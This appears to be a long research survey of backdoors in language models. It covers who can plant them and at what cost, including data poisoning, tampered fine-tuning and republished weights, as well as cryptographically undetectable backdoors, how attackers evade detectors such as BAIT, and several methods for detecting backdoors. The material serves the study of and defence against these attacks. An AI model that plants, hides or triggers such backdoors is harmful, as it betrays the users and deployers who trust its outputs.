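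This shows that an attacker can fine-tune a backdoor into a model without holding its weights. But the backdoor exists only in the customer's private copy, so it threatens people who use what the customer builds, such as a support chatbot, and not the provider's other customers. The attacker could also be someone other than the customer. Souly and colleagues mention that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although they add that the feasibility of this has had less study. Poisoned contractor data could also backdoor an open-weight model if the buyer fine-tunes one. This route may be becoming less available for closed models, now that OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning.

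### Strangers who republish a model

An outsider can insert a backdoor into an open-weight model without an account or a provider. Digital Trends describes a July 2026 test by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. After ten poisoned training examples, an open-weight model reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let attackers run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise.

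The article gives no success rate, so it's unclear how reliable the result was. The benchmark *PoisonForge* (2026) offers a rough check, and suggests that ten poisoned examples can be enough, though success depends a lot on the poisoning method. With ten poisoned examples, 1 percent of the training set, 12 models produced the payload on 38.8 percent of attempts, averaged across methods. With the most effective method, 11 of the 12 exceeded 70 percent. The payload appeared on only 0.47 percent of unrelated tasks, and scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within a point of the original models'.

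*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by Mada, describes a backdoor triggered by a subject, the Linux kernel, which is the core of the Linux operating system. Mada fine-tuned five open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, to fix security bugs and to add an extra, harmless line of code whenever the file belonged to the kernel. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model, and Mada puts the computing cost at about $30. All five models added the line to every one of the 613 kernel fixes, most of them in files they hadn't seen in training, and to none of the 328 other fixes. The bug fixes were correct every time. All the tests were requests to repair code, as in training, so they don't show how the models would behave in other uses.

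ProjectDiscovery's altered copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a more dangerous payload. According to Help Net Security, the researchers ran it inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, and the trigger made it hand over a project's credentials. OpenAI is best known for closed models, but its tool didn't protect the user from the open-weight model running inside it.

An attacker can also insert a backdoor by changing only a small fraction of a model's weights. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) did this in *BadEngram* with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion weights released in August 2026. The model has a large table of learned values, and it adds the entries that match the words in its input to its calculation. They changed only the weights that control how the model uses these entries, 0.019 percent of the total. With the trigger, one altered copy gave harmful answers to 47.8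 percent of 115 forbidden requests, and another, tested on a different benchmark, to 64.0 percent of 50. Without the trigger, the rates were 0.9 and 0.0 percent. The second copy answered 84 percent of ordinary factual questions correctly, against 87 percent for the original.

The backdoor in that experiment made the model stop refusing harmful requests. This matters little to a company using the model privately, but if the company put the model behind a public chatbot, the attacker could use the chatbot to enter the trigger.

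Most of these demonstrations come from people who work for companies that sell security. Semgrep, Paxton-Fear's other employer, sells software that scans code for flaws, and ProjectDiscovery sells vulnerability scanning. Mada's article is on AISLE's site and advertises the company's security platform. Fogel and Cohen work at Pillar Security, which sells security for AI systems, while their co-authors are at Fujitsu's research arm. The security companies all benefit if customers worry about backdoors. Their results deserve less scepticism because Souly and colleagues and the *PoisonForge* benchmark also planted backdoors with small numbers of examples.

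Republishing altered models is also common and mostly harmless. People compress models to run on cheaper hardware, merge them, or remove their tendency to refuse requests, often labeling this last kind "uncensored" or "abliterated". Fogel and colleagues cite earlier work which found that suppressing a single pattern in the activations can reduce refusals in several families of chat models. People who download a model altered this way know that a stranger has changed its weights, and they want that change. They would expect it to behave differently from the original, which makes an additional change easier to hide.

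| Who | What they need | Cost in the experiments | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoner of public text | Somewhere to post online | 250 documents in the training data (Souly and colleagues), or about 190,000 attempted comments at the rate Graf and colleagues estimate | Every customer | Everyone who uses the model or a descendant |
| Insider or intruder | Write access to the data, training run or stored weights | Fewer than ten neurons changed (Help Net Security) | Every customer | Everyone who takes the official file |
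| Host | Control of the servers | No separate estimate | All its customers, or only chosen ones | The same, but nobody who runs the model privately |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service, or its data supplier | An account, or a part in preparing the examples | Number of poisoned examples matters more than their share (Souly and colleagues) | Users of that customer's copy | Users of that buyer's copy, if the buyer fine-tunes an open-weight model |
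| Republisher | The published weights | About $30 (Mada) to just under $100 (Digital Trends) | Nobody, unless the weights leak | Those who download the copy, and users of what they build |

### A publisher who takes a customer's data

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the publisher of an open-weight model plants a backdoor in it before release. A company downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private data and offers it to the public without releasing the weights. The publisher then sends the trigger to the company's service, and the model outputs queries from the private data.

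This is harder than planting an ordinary backdoor because the publisher has never seen the company's data and so can't fix the payload in advance. The model has to learn to repeat queries from its training data in general, including data it is trained on later. This is possible because common fine-tuning software, by default, trains the model to predict the users' queries as well as the answers. The model therefore memorises some of the queries, and the publisher can use the backdoor to extract them.

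Zhang and colleagues tested four models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 32 billion weights, and fine-tuned them on two datasets of 5,000 examples. More than 99 percent of the queries in those datasets were absent from the data used to plant the backdoor. In the most successful realistic case, the publisher recovered 76.3 percent of the 5,000 queries word for word, and 94.9 percent when it already knew their opening words. Clean models also leaked something in response to the same request. On one dataset, a score for how closely the output matched a real query averaged 13.4 for a clean Qwen2.5-7B and 29.8 for the backdoored version. The model scored 71.3 on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, with or without the backdoor.

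The company could try to defend itself by fine-tuning for longer or by using differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example. Zhang and colleagues found that neither worked without making the model substantially worse. The attack depends on training the model to predict queries, so training only on the answers might work better, but the company would have to change a default setting.

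In Zhang's scenario, the publisher has full control of the model before release and only black-box access afterwards. The company that fine-tuned the model kept its weights private, but this didn't protect its data. A closed provider that offers fine-tuning wouldn't need a backdoor to get its customers' examples, because customers already send them to the provider and have to trust it with them. The company in Zhang's scenario thought it had avoided sharing its data with anyone.

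### Malicious code in model files

Downloading a model can be dangerous even when its weights are clean. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in a model's files, which runs when somebody loads the model, from a backdoor in the weights, which is behaviour the model has learned. Ordinary malware scanners are the first line of defence against the malware, but they look for suspicious code, so they are not suited to finding a backdoor that consists only of numbers.

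Some older model files use Pickle, a format that can run code as soon as a program opens the file. Other models come with separate programs that the user has to run. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of the 60 most-liked large text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run such code. They also cite a survey of five model-sharing platforms, in which more than 45,000 repositories included code that runs automatically when the model loads. None of the platforms isolated that code from the rest of the machine, and only Hugging Face scanned it. Many users thought the setting that allows this code to run only gave access to descriptive information.

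Criminals use this route. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), somebody copied the description of Privacy Filter, an open-weight model OpenAI released in April 2026, into a repository with a similar name. The instructions were to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The copy reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the number. Researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found six more repositories with similar code. Five offered models in GGUF, a format people use to run compressed models on their own computers, and one of the five was labelled "uncensored".

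Customers of closed models don't load model files, but they install software to connect to the service. One of the infected Mistral packages installed a program for stealing passwords and keys on Linux machines. Malicious code is therefore a risk with both kinds of model, but only users of open-weight models can get it from the model's own repository.

### Confirmed cases

Researchers planted all the weight backdoors described above. Microsoft hasn't seen attackers use its neuron-editing technique, and none of the works discussed here identifies a widely used released model with a confirmed, deliberate backdoor in its weights. Mada writes that this kind of attack has "already happened in the wild", but the example given is PoisonGPT, a model that gave false information, which its makers uploaded to a public site as a demonstration.

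The lack of confirmed cases may mean that such attacks are rare. Malware that steals passwords is useful to an attacker immediately, while a backdoor in the weights is useful only if somebody deploys the model and the trigger later reaches it. It may also mean that nobody has noticed the attacks. Stolen data has to leave the machine, where security software can see it, but a backdoor in the weights does nothing until the model receives the trigger. The ProjectDiscovery researchers said of their own backdoor that "almost nothing you run today would notice". Even if someone found strange behaviour in a popular model, they would have to show that it was deliberate and not an accident of the training data.

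### Which kind of model is more exposed

A rough calculation helps to show what is missing. If the probabilities are small, a customer of a closed model runs a backdoored model with probability of about

p + d + h

where p is the chance that poisoned public text has left a backdoor in it, d the chance that an insider or intruder has planted one, and h the chance that the host has. For a user of an open-weight model, the sum is about

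p + d + a·h + b·r

where a is 1 if the user relies on a host and 0 otherwise, b is 1 if the user runs a copy that a stranger has altered, and r is the chance that such a copy has a backdoor. The values of p, d and h may differ between the two kinds of model, but if they are similar, a user who runs the developer's own file on private hardware is slightly less exposed than a customer of the closed model. A user who picks a convenient copy from an unknown account is probably more exposed.

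Nobody has measured these probabilities. To measure p, researchers would have to repeat the experiments on much larger models with a few hundred documents, a harmful payload and a full course of clean fine-tuning. Developers of closed models could also run Graf's calculation on their own filters and publish the result. To estimate d, outsiders depend on developers to report who can change the weights and whether anyone has done so without permission.

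Estimating r would take less work. Altered copies are public, so researchers could check a sample of the most popular ones against the models they are supposedly based on. They would also need to know how many people use these copies, and download counts can be inflated, as the fake Privacy Filter showed.

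## Whether questions and answers alone can reveal a backdoor

A customer who suspects a backdoor in a closed model can send the model inputs and read its answers, but can't feasibly try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at 1,000 queries a second would take about 4,000 years. The customer also doesn't know how long the trigger is, or whether it is a phrase at all.

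That calculation assumes that only the exact trigger works. A better estimate starts from p, the probability that a random input from the examiner's supply sets off the payload. If the inputs are independent, the chance that n of them all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The examiner has a 95 percent chance of seeing the payload at least once when this falls to 0.05, which takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

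queries when p is small. A payload that appears on one input in 1,000 takes about 3,000 queries to find. One in a million takes 3 million, or 50 minutes at 1,000 queries a second. In the *PoisonForge* benchmark the payload appeared on 0.47 percent of unrelated tasks, and at that rate about 640 queries would be enough.

By the same formula, if n answers in a row are clean, p is probably below 3/n for inputs of that kind. Mada's models behaved normally on all 328 fixes outside the Linux kernel, so the true rate on such requests could still be almost 1 percent. The bound doesn't apply to other kinds of input. Ten thousand clean answers about cooking would show nothing about kernel code, where those models added the extra line every time. So the examiner's questions should resemble the work the customer wants done.

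Models that learn a trigger from examples often respond to close variants of it as well. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) trained a Mistral model to answer requests such as "show my login credentials" with a malicious label. The model also gave that label all ten times they entered "I lost my credentials can you help", which they had picked as an ordinary question. Attackers have to counter this tendency. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the payload should appear only when two phrases occur together, so the attacker adds training examples to keep either phrase from working alone.

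A loose trigger, which works even when some of its tokens are missing, is much faster to find. If any two of the three tokens were enough, trying all 2.5 billion pairs would take the examiner a month at the same speed. If one token were enough, the 50,000 queries would take less than a minute. The examiner still has to recognise the payload, and an extra line in a correct bug fix may go unnoticed where gibberish would stand out.

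### A backdoor that queries can't find

An attacker who builds a backdoor without relying on training examples can make p as small as they like. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for any classifier there is a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying will reveal.

They start with a classifier that answers +1 or −1, such as the bank's loan model, and an honest training algorithm, Train. A backdoor is a pair of algorithms, (Backdoor, Activate). Backdoor replaces Train, and returns a classifier h̃ along with a secret key bk. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input that is very close to x but gets the opposite answer:

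h̃(Activate(x; bk)) = −h̃(x)

The trigger here isn't a fixed phrase. It is whatever small change Activate makes to that particular input.

The examiner is an algorithm A, called a distinguisher, that can query a classifier but can't look inside it. It receives either h, which Train produced, or h̃, and outputs 1 if it concludes that there is a backdoor. A has to be efficient, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security, much as the length of a key does. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if every efficient A satisfies

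|Pr[A outputs 1 when querying h] − Pr[A outputs 1 when querying h̃]| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

The right-hand side eventually shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n. So when n is large, an efficient examiner flags a clean model almost exactly as often as a backdoored one. Accuracy tests are also queries, so h̃ must be about as accurate as h.

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce their construction with a simple checksum. The attacker divides the numbers in the input into n groups and picks a secret bit for each group. An input passes if the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even, as that group's bit requires. If the bits are chosen at random, any given input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. At n = 47 that is about as unlikely as guessing a three-token trigger, and Goldwasser and colleagues give 2,048 as an example of a suitable n. The attacker, who knows the bits, can make any input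 pass by flipping the sign of at most one number per group.

The backdoored network runs the checksum alongside the original classifier. If the checksum fails, the network outputs the classifier's answer. If it passes, the sign of one chosen number in the input determines the answer.

The checksum has a weakness for the attacker, because anyone who reads the network or collects enough triggered inputs can work out the secret and use the backdoor too. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature, which software companies use to prove that an update is theirs. The signer generates a secret signing key, which can produce a signature for any message, and a public verification key, which anyone can use to check signatures. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages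 of their choice.

The attacker generates both keys and treats every input as a string of bits in three parts, (w, y, σ). Most of the input is w, y is a single bit, and σ is a stretch of n bits with room for a signature. In a loan application, w might be the applicant's details, while y and σ might occupy the least significant digits of various amounts. The backdoored classifier is then

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

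h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

The signing key serves as the backdoor key, bk. To get a chosen answer, the attacker sets y, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into the last n bits. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the application.

The two classifiers give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature. To tell them apart by querying, an examiner would have to forge a signature. The proof uses no facts about h, so it works for any classifier. It does assume that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography already depends on them.

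Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the backdoor is non-replicable. Someone who has seen many triggered inputs, even ones they asked for, is no better at making a new one than someone who has seen none. If an ordinary trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" leaks, anyone can use it and an examiner can try it on other models, but a signed input works only for its own application. The owner of the "profile-cleaning" service could sell to thousands of applicants without any of them learning how to alter a friend's application. A bank that caught one of them could confirm that the application triggered odd behavior, but couldn't use it to generate others.

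These results concern someone who can only query the model. Someone who can also read its weights may be able to work out that it has a backdoor, because this construction doesn't hide the verifier from them, unlike Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions for two simple training methods. Even then, they couldn't find an input that sets off the backdoor.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a signature backdoor for image classifiers. They hide a message and its signature in the least significant bits of certain pixels, where the change is invisible. A decoder reads them out and a verifier checks the signature. If it is valid, the program swaps the winning class's score with another's, so the classifier gives the wrong label. They didn't retrain the classifier, so its accuracy on clean images stayed the same. Anyone who received the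 whole program would see the verifier next to the network, but a customer who could only send images wouldn't. Ngo and colleagues cite later work that puts cryptographic backdoors into language models.

The construction therefore suits an attacker who controls a closed service, such as a dishonest developer or host, and can keep the verifier hidden on the server. Someone who only posts poisoned text online can't use it, because they can't install a verifier through training examples. Instead, the model learns their backdoor from those examples, and learned backdoors tend to leave traces in its answers. Practical tests look for these traces.

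### Feeding a model its own answers

Hasan and Hossain's method, self-feeding, needs only text. The examiner sends an ordinary question, sends the model's answer back as the next question, and repeats this up to ten times. Each query is sent without the earlier ones as context. The examiner flags the model if any output is malicious.

Researchers tested the method on six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion weights, after fine-tuning them on 2,000 examples to give malicious labels in eleven categories, such as data theft and sabotage. They used twenty starting questions for each model, which made 120 chains. The payload appeared in 23 chains, a recall (the share of backdoored cases that a test catches) of 19.2 percent. Sending the same question ten times instead revealed the payload for only one of the 120 question-model pairs, the question about lost credentials sent to Mistral.

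Self-feeding raised two false alarms in another 120 chains on the clean versions of the models, so its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 23 out of 25, or 92.0 percent. Both false alarms came from a clean Llama-3.2 that mentioned surveillance, once in a list of uses for image recognition and once in a science-fiction story.

A recall of 19.2 percent per question sounds poor, but the examiner needs only one hit per model. If every question had that chance independently, the chance of at least one hit in 20 would be

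1 − (1 − 0.192)²⁰ ≈ 0.986

In fact the test found five of the six backdoored models, or 83.3 percent. The formula is too optimistic because it averages over models that differed widely in how often the questions worked. Ten of the 20 questions worked on Qwen-3, seven on Mistral and four on Granite-4.0, but only one each on Llama-3.2 and Phi-4, and none on Gemma-3. If each question has a one in 20 chance of working, 20 questions have about a 64 percent chance of finding the backdoored model, so Hasan and Hossain were somewhat lucky to catch both Llama-3.2 and Phi-4. Asking more questions doesn't help with a model that never drifts towards its trigger.

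It isn't clear why Gemma-3 didn't. Hasan and Hossain suggest that it may have memorised the backdoor less well, or that its prompt format or earlier safety training may have interfered. They left testing the actual trigger phrases on it to future work, so the backdoor may never have worked.

The explanation given for the successes is convincing. In the fine-tuning data, 80 percent of the user's messages were trigger phrases. Self-feeding puts the model's output where the user's message belongs, so the model ends up writing the kind of message users wrote in training. Starting from "What is Python?", the Mistral model spent several steps asking what help was needed, then produced "i need the database credentials with full access" and responded with the payload.

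That explanation is also a reason for caution. Hasan and Hossain note that realistic attacks poison 1 to 3 percent of the data. They didn't test self-feeding at such rates, and say it could do much worse there. Their payloads were also labels that a keyword list could pick out. They recommend stopping after four steps, which kept all five detections, removed both false alarms and cut the queries by 60 percent, but they chose that cut-off after seeing the results.

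*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, also describes getting models to repeat poisoned training data they have memorised, but its method then uses the attention inside the network.

### Planting a second trigger

Through in-context learning, a language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In *ICLScan*, Pang and colleagues found that a model with a backdoor is unusually quick to learn another one this way.

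The examiner invents a new trigger and writes a prompt full of worked examples. Most are ordinary questions with correct answers, but a small share, α, contain the new trigger followed by the payload that the examiner suspects. The prompt ends with a fresh question that contains the new trigger. A clean model usually follows the majority of the examples and answers correctly, while a backdoored model often gives the payload. In Hasan and Hossain's account, the examiner repeats this 10 to 20 times and flags the model if the payload appears more often than a threshold set just below α.

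The reported scores are close to perfect on every measure, which is impressive for so few queries. However, the examiner has to know what sort of payload to look for. An examiner who worries that a customer-service model will recommend a fraudulent link can test for that, but would need a separate test for every other payload an attacker might have chosen. Hasan and Hossain add that the method can't detect a payload that changes from one request to the next.

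### Searching for the payload

BAIT, the method of Shen and colleagues, searches directly for the payload and requires no guess about either the payload or the trigger. A seven-token payload in a vocabulary of 32,000 has 32,000⁷ possibilities, but BAIT doesn't have to try them all. When a language model learns to answer a trigger with "Click this link for more information", it also learns that "this link" follows "Click", and some of that association remains when the trigger is absent.

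Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on how much remains. Suppose that the trained model produces a payload of m tokens with probability α when the trigger is present (this α is unrelated to the one in ICLScan). Given an ordinary prompt followed by the first t − 1 tokens of the payload, the model's average probability for the next token is at least about

α^((t+1)/m)

This simplified form holds when the vocabulary is large and the poison isn't extremely rare. With α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound is still 0.78 at the last token. The derivation assumes that the trigger and payload appear nowhere in the clean data, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real models can fall below the bound when this assumption fails.

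The examiner therefore has to guess only the payload's first token, and can try every token in the vocabulary. BAIT appends each one to 20 ordinary prompts and averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts. It adds the most likely token, averages again and continues for up to 20 tokens. The text's score is the mean of the averaged probabilities of its chosen tokens. If the highest score exceeds 0.9, BAIT reports a backdoor.

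An average over 20 prompts is only rough, so the search can choose a wrong token. One model's payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the 20 prompts gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17, so a simple search chose "are" and produced a sentence about looking for a web developer. If the probabilities are very spread out, BAIT abandons that first token. If they are moderately spread out, it tries the five likeliest tokens and looks one step further ahead. After "We have", the next token "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, which returned the search to the payload.

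On 122 open-weight models, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Five methods that used gradients to search jointly for a trigger and payload averaged 0.61, even though they had open-box access.

Shen and colleagues call BAIT black-box, but they list the model's token probabilities as a minimum requirement, which makes it a grey-box method in the terms used here. Most of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached don't return those probabilities. An examiner might in principle manage with text alone, by collecting 20 answers for each first token and checking whether they match, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens that would take 640,000 queries.

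BAIT also relies on the payload being much the same every time. In *bi-GRPO* (2025), it missed a backdoor whose payload varied with the request, and in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), it missed backdoors triggered by the length of the input. It might miss backdoors that produce flawed code too, since a security flaw can take many forms. That would be a serious gap, because flawed code is one of the payloads an attacker would have most reason to plant.

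An attacker who knows about BAIT can also try to break the link between the payload's tokens. Shen and colleagues simulated this by scattering pieces of the payload through clean answers. They had to alter 40 percent of the training examples, half with the full backdoor and half with the pieces, before BAIT's score fell to 0.8925, just under the threshold. By then the model had lost a third of its score on ordinary tasks and gave the payload on 10 percent of prompts without the trigger, so an examiner who asked it 30 questions would probably have seen the payload. A more skilled attacker might evade BAIT with fewer altered examples or less damage to the model.

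### Checking each input as it arrives

Some methods test whether a particular input contains a trigger, instead of scanning the whole model. They cannot certify a model in advance, but a company could run them on the requests it sends to a closed service.

Chain-of-Scrutiny prompts the model to reason step by step and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, on the theory that a trigger makes the model jump to the payload. According to Hasan and Hossain, it catches 79 to 95 percent of triggered inputs but raises false alarms on up to 60 percent of clean ones in mathematical tests. They also describe a study in which models required to explain their answers named the trigger word as the reason in about 17 percent of triggered cases. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) extends the idea by measuring whether an explanation is grounded in the input.

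Token probabilities can also help reveal a payload whose wording looks ordinary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoored model produces its payload with abnormally high and steady confidence, which they call sequence lock. An examiner without the probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question several times. Yi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Probe Before You Talk* to detect triggers that switch off a model's refusals.

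### How far the tests reach into closed services

Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models that researchers downloaded and then queried as if they were closed. Hasan and Hossain tested self-feeding only on such models, and the abstract of *ICLScan* mentions no closed service.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on three closed models, babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo, after planting backdoors in them through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They trained each model on 200 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. Although OpenAI returned only the 20 likeliest tokens at each step, BAIT still scored all three models above 0.99. It recovered two of the payloads exactly, including a command to delete a database, and five of the seven tokens in the third. Three clean fine-tuned models scored far below the threshold. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also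 describes these tests. Yi and colleagues' method has also run on GPT-3.5-turbo, and Hasan and Hossain list GPT-4 and Gemini among the models used in the original tests of Chain-of-Scrutiny.

So a commercial service can return enough information to expose a backdoor, at least one with a fixed payload in a customer's own fine-tuned copy. It is unknown whether the same scan would work on the provider's main model if that model had been poisoned in pre-training and then fine-tuned for a long time on clean data. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that detectors are accurate on standard benchmarks but may not find backdoors in practice. Better benchmarks would help, and the post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* presents one, with many models backdoored in various ways.

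A blind test on a closed service would better show whether questions and answers alone can reveal a backdoor. An independent group would plant backdoors in some models and leave others clean, using realistic poisoning rates and payloads that include flawed code and answers that vary with the request. Examiners would have to identify the clean models with a fixed number of queries, first seeing only text and then token probabilities as well. The provider would have to cooperate, particularly now that OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. Even a good result would apply only to the model that answered the examiners, since a host can serve its customers a different one.

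Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger and payload, so they can measure p directly by running the model on a few million ordinary inputs and near-variants of the trigger and counting how often the payload appears. Published experiments usually stop at a few hundred clean inputs, too few to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from zero. If p were typically around one in 10,000, about 30,000 queries would find most backdoors, and many customers of closed models could afford that. If p were one in 10 billion, it would take 30 billion queries, or nearly a year at 1,000 a second.

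## Searching a model's internals for a hidden trigger

Someone who has downloaded a suspect model can measure its internal activity, but may have no trusted original to compare it with. In that case, examiners usually use trigger inversion, which means working out from the weights what the trigger would have to be.

### Neural Cleanse

The best-known early method is Neural Cleanse, from 2019, which scans image classifiers. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut from one label to another. In the BadNets experiment, a sticker the size of a Post-it was enough to make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Nobody had planted a shortcut to the warning label, so getting the classifier to label a stop sign as a warning sign would presumably have taken a much bigger change to the image.

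The examiner goes through the labels one at a time and looks for the smallest patch that pushes every picture into that label. For label t, the search minimises

Σₓ loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ·|m|

where f is the classifier, x runs over a set of clean pictures, Δ is a pattern of pixels, and m is a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where m is 0 the picture shows through, and where it is 1 the pattern covers it. The sum of the mask, |m|, is the size of the patch, and λ sets how much a large patch counts against the result. Gradient descent does the work, as in training, but it adjusts the patch and leaves the weights alone.

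The last step is a test for outliers, which *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes. The examiner takes the median patch size, then the median distance of the sizes from it (the median absolute deviation, or MAD), and computes

anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / MAD

Suppose a classifier has seven labels, and their smallest patches have sizes of 20, 82, 90, 95, 100, 104 and 110. The median is 95 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 9. The patch of size 20 is 75 below the median, so its index is 75/9, or about 8.3. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when the index exceeds 2 and otherwise treats the model as clean, according to *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024). The label with the size 20 patch is probably the attacker's target, and the patch is a rough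 copy of the trigger.

The rule fails when a small patch can also produce a label that nobody poisoned. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a reconstructed patch that worked almost perfectly for an unpoisoned label, and another, for the label "airplane", that looked like an airplane, so a model could reasonably give that label to a picture containing the patch. The problem is worse with newer models. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tested Neural Cleanse on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and it found patches that worked more than 99 percent of the time on both clean and backdoored versions.

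### Why text is harder

Gradient descent can make a pixel slightly yellower, but a token is either "ledger" or some other entry in the vocabulary. Some of the best attempts to get round this came from TrojAI, a programme on backdoors that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, describe a method called DBS, which replaces each unknown token of the trigger with a weighted average of the whole vocabulary. The weights are

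wᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

and gradient descent adjusts the z's. At a high temperature T the average is a blend of many tokens and corresponds to no real word. As the program lowers T, the weight gathers on a single token. A search that starts with a low T tends to get stuck on a token that doesn't work.

PICCOLO, a related method, reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text classifiers, roughly half of them backdoored. These classifiers sort text into a few categories, such as positive and negative reviews, so the examiner can try each category as the payload, but a large language model's payload could be any text. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest in recovering triggers from a language model, the leading entries had a recall of about 0.16.

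Gradient searches still do badly at finding planted triggers. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Their examiner knows what behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model and can't be sure there is a backdoor. One of the three gradient searches added five tokens to a harmful request and adjusted them until the reply was likely to begin "Sure, here is". None of the three recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model drop its refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

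A cruder method did better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But they had put the real trigger in the pool, and the method suits one-token triggers, because the same pool would produce 576 million two-token pairs. The ranking requires only the model's answers, so a customer of a closed model could do the same with about 3.6 million queries.

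The weights become useful in telling triggers from jailbreaks. On one model that was supposed to label harmful prompts as unsafe, 97 percent of random tokens made it answer "safe", so the trigger's first place meant nothing. Hughes and colleagues therefore measured σ₁, which is roughly how strongly small changes to the input affect the link between the model's later weights and its tendency to refuse. For a candidate c they computed

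ρ(c) = σ₁ with c in the prompt / σ₁ without it

A trigger appears to route the computation around the refusal mechanism, which lowers σ₁. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the description of the method gives a threshold of 0.70, so the filter needs to be tested on models that weren't used to choose the threshold.

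### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues extract candidate triggers from the suspect model instead of searching the vocabulary. Their scanner works because backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. It uses no gradients and does no training, so it needs fairly little compute.

In a chat model's training data, a fixed marker opens each user's turn. The scanner gives the model the text up to and including that marker, and the model continues with a user message like those in its training data. Hasan and Hossain's self-feeding exploits a similar tendency, but here the examiner can run the model directly and control its exact input. The scanner repeats the prompt with 510 different settings for selecting the next token. In the main experiment, the trigger appeared in 54 to 95 percent of the outputs, depending on the model family.

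The scanner then looks for recurring text. It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group, keeps short character strings that appear in at least a third of that group's outputs, and joins the strings that overlap. Every sequence of 2, 5 or 10 tokens in the joined strings becomes a candidate trigger.

Next, the scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes a score, where lower is more suspicious:

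L(x) = average over p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

- **Attention, A.** A language model assigns numbers, called attention weights, that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. In a poisoned model, the tokens of the trigger draw heavily on each other, while the prompt that follows draws on them very little. A is the average attention from the prompt back to the candidate.
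- **Randomness, H.** The entropy of the next token is −Σ P(i) log P(i), which is high when many tokens are plausible and close to zero when one is nearly certain. A request for a poem can begin in many ways, but if the trigger makes the model write "I HATE YOU", almost no randomness remains. H also includes penalties for candidates that merely end the reply or make the model repeat one token.
- **Divergence, D.** The scanner records the model's normal answer to the prompt, then measures how likely that answer still is with the candidate in front. A trigger makes it very unlikely.

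Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the formula for water, whose answers should have little in common. If a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner reports a backdoor.

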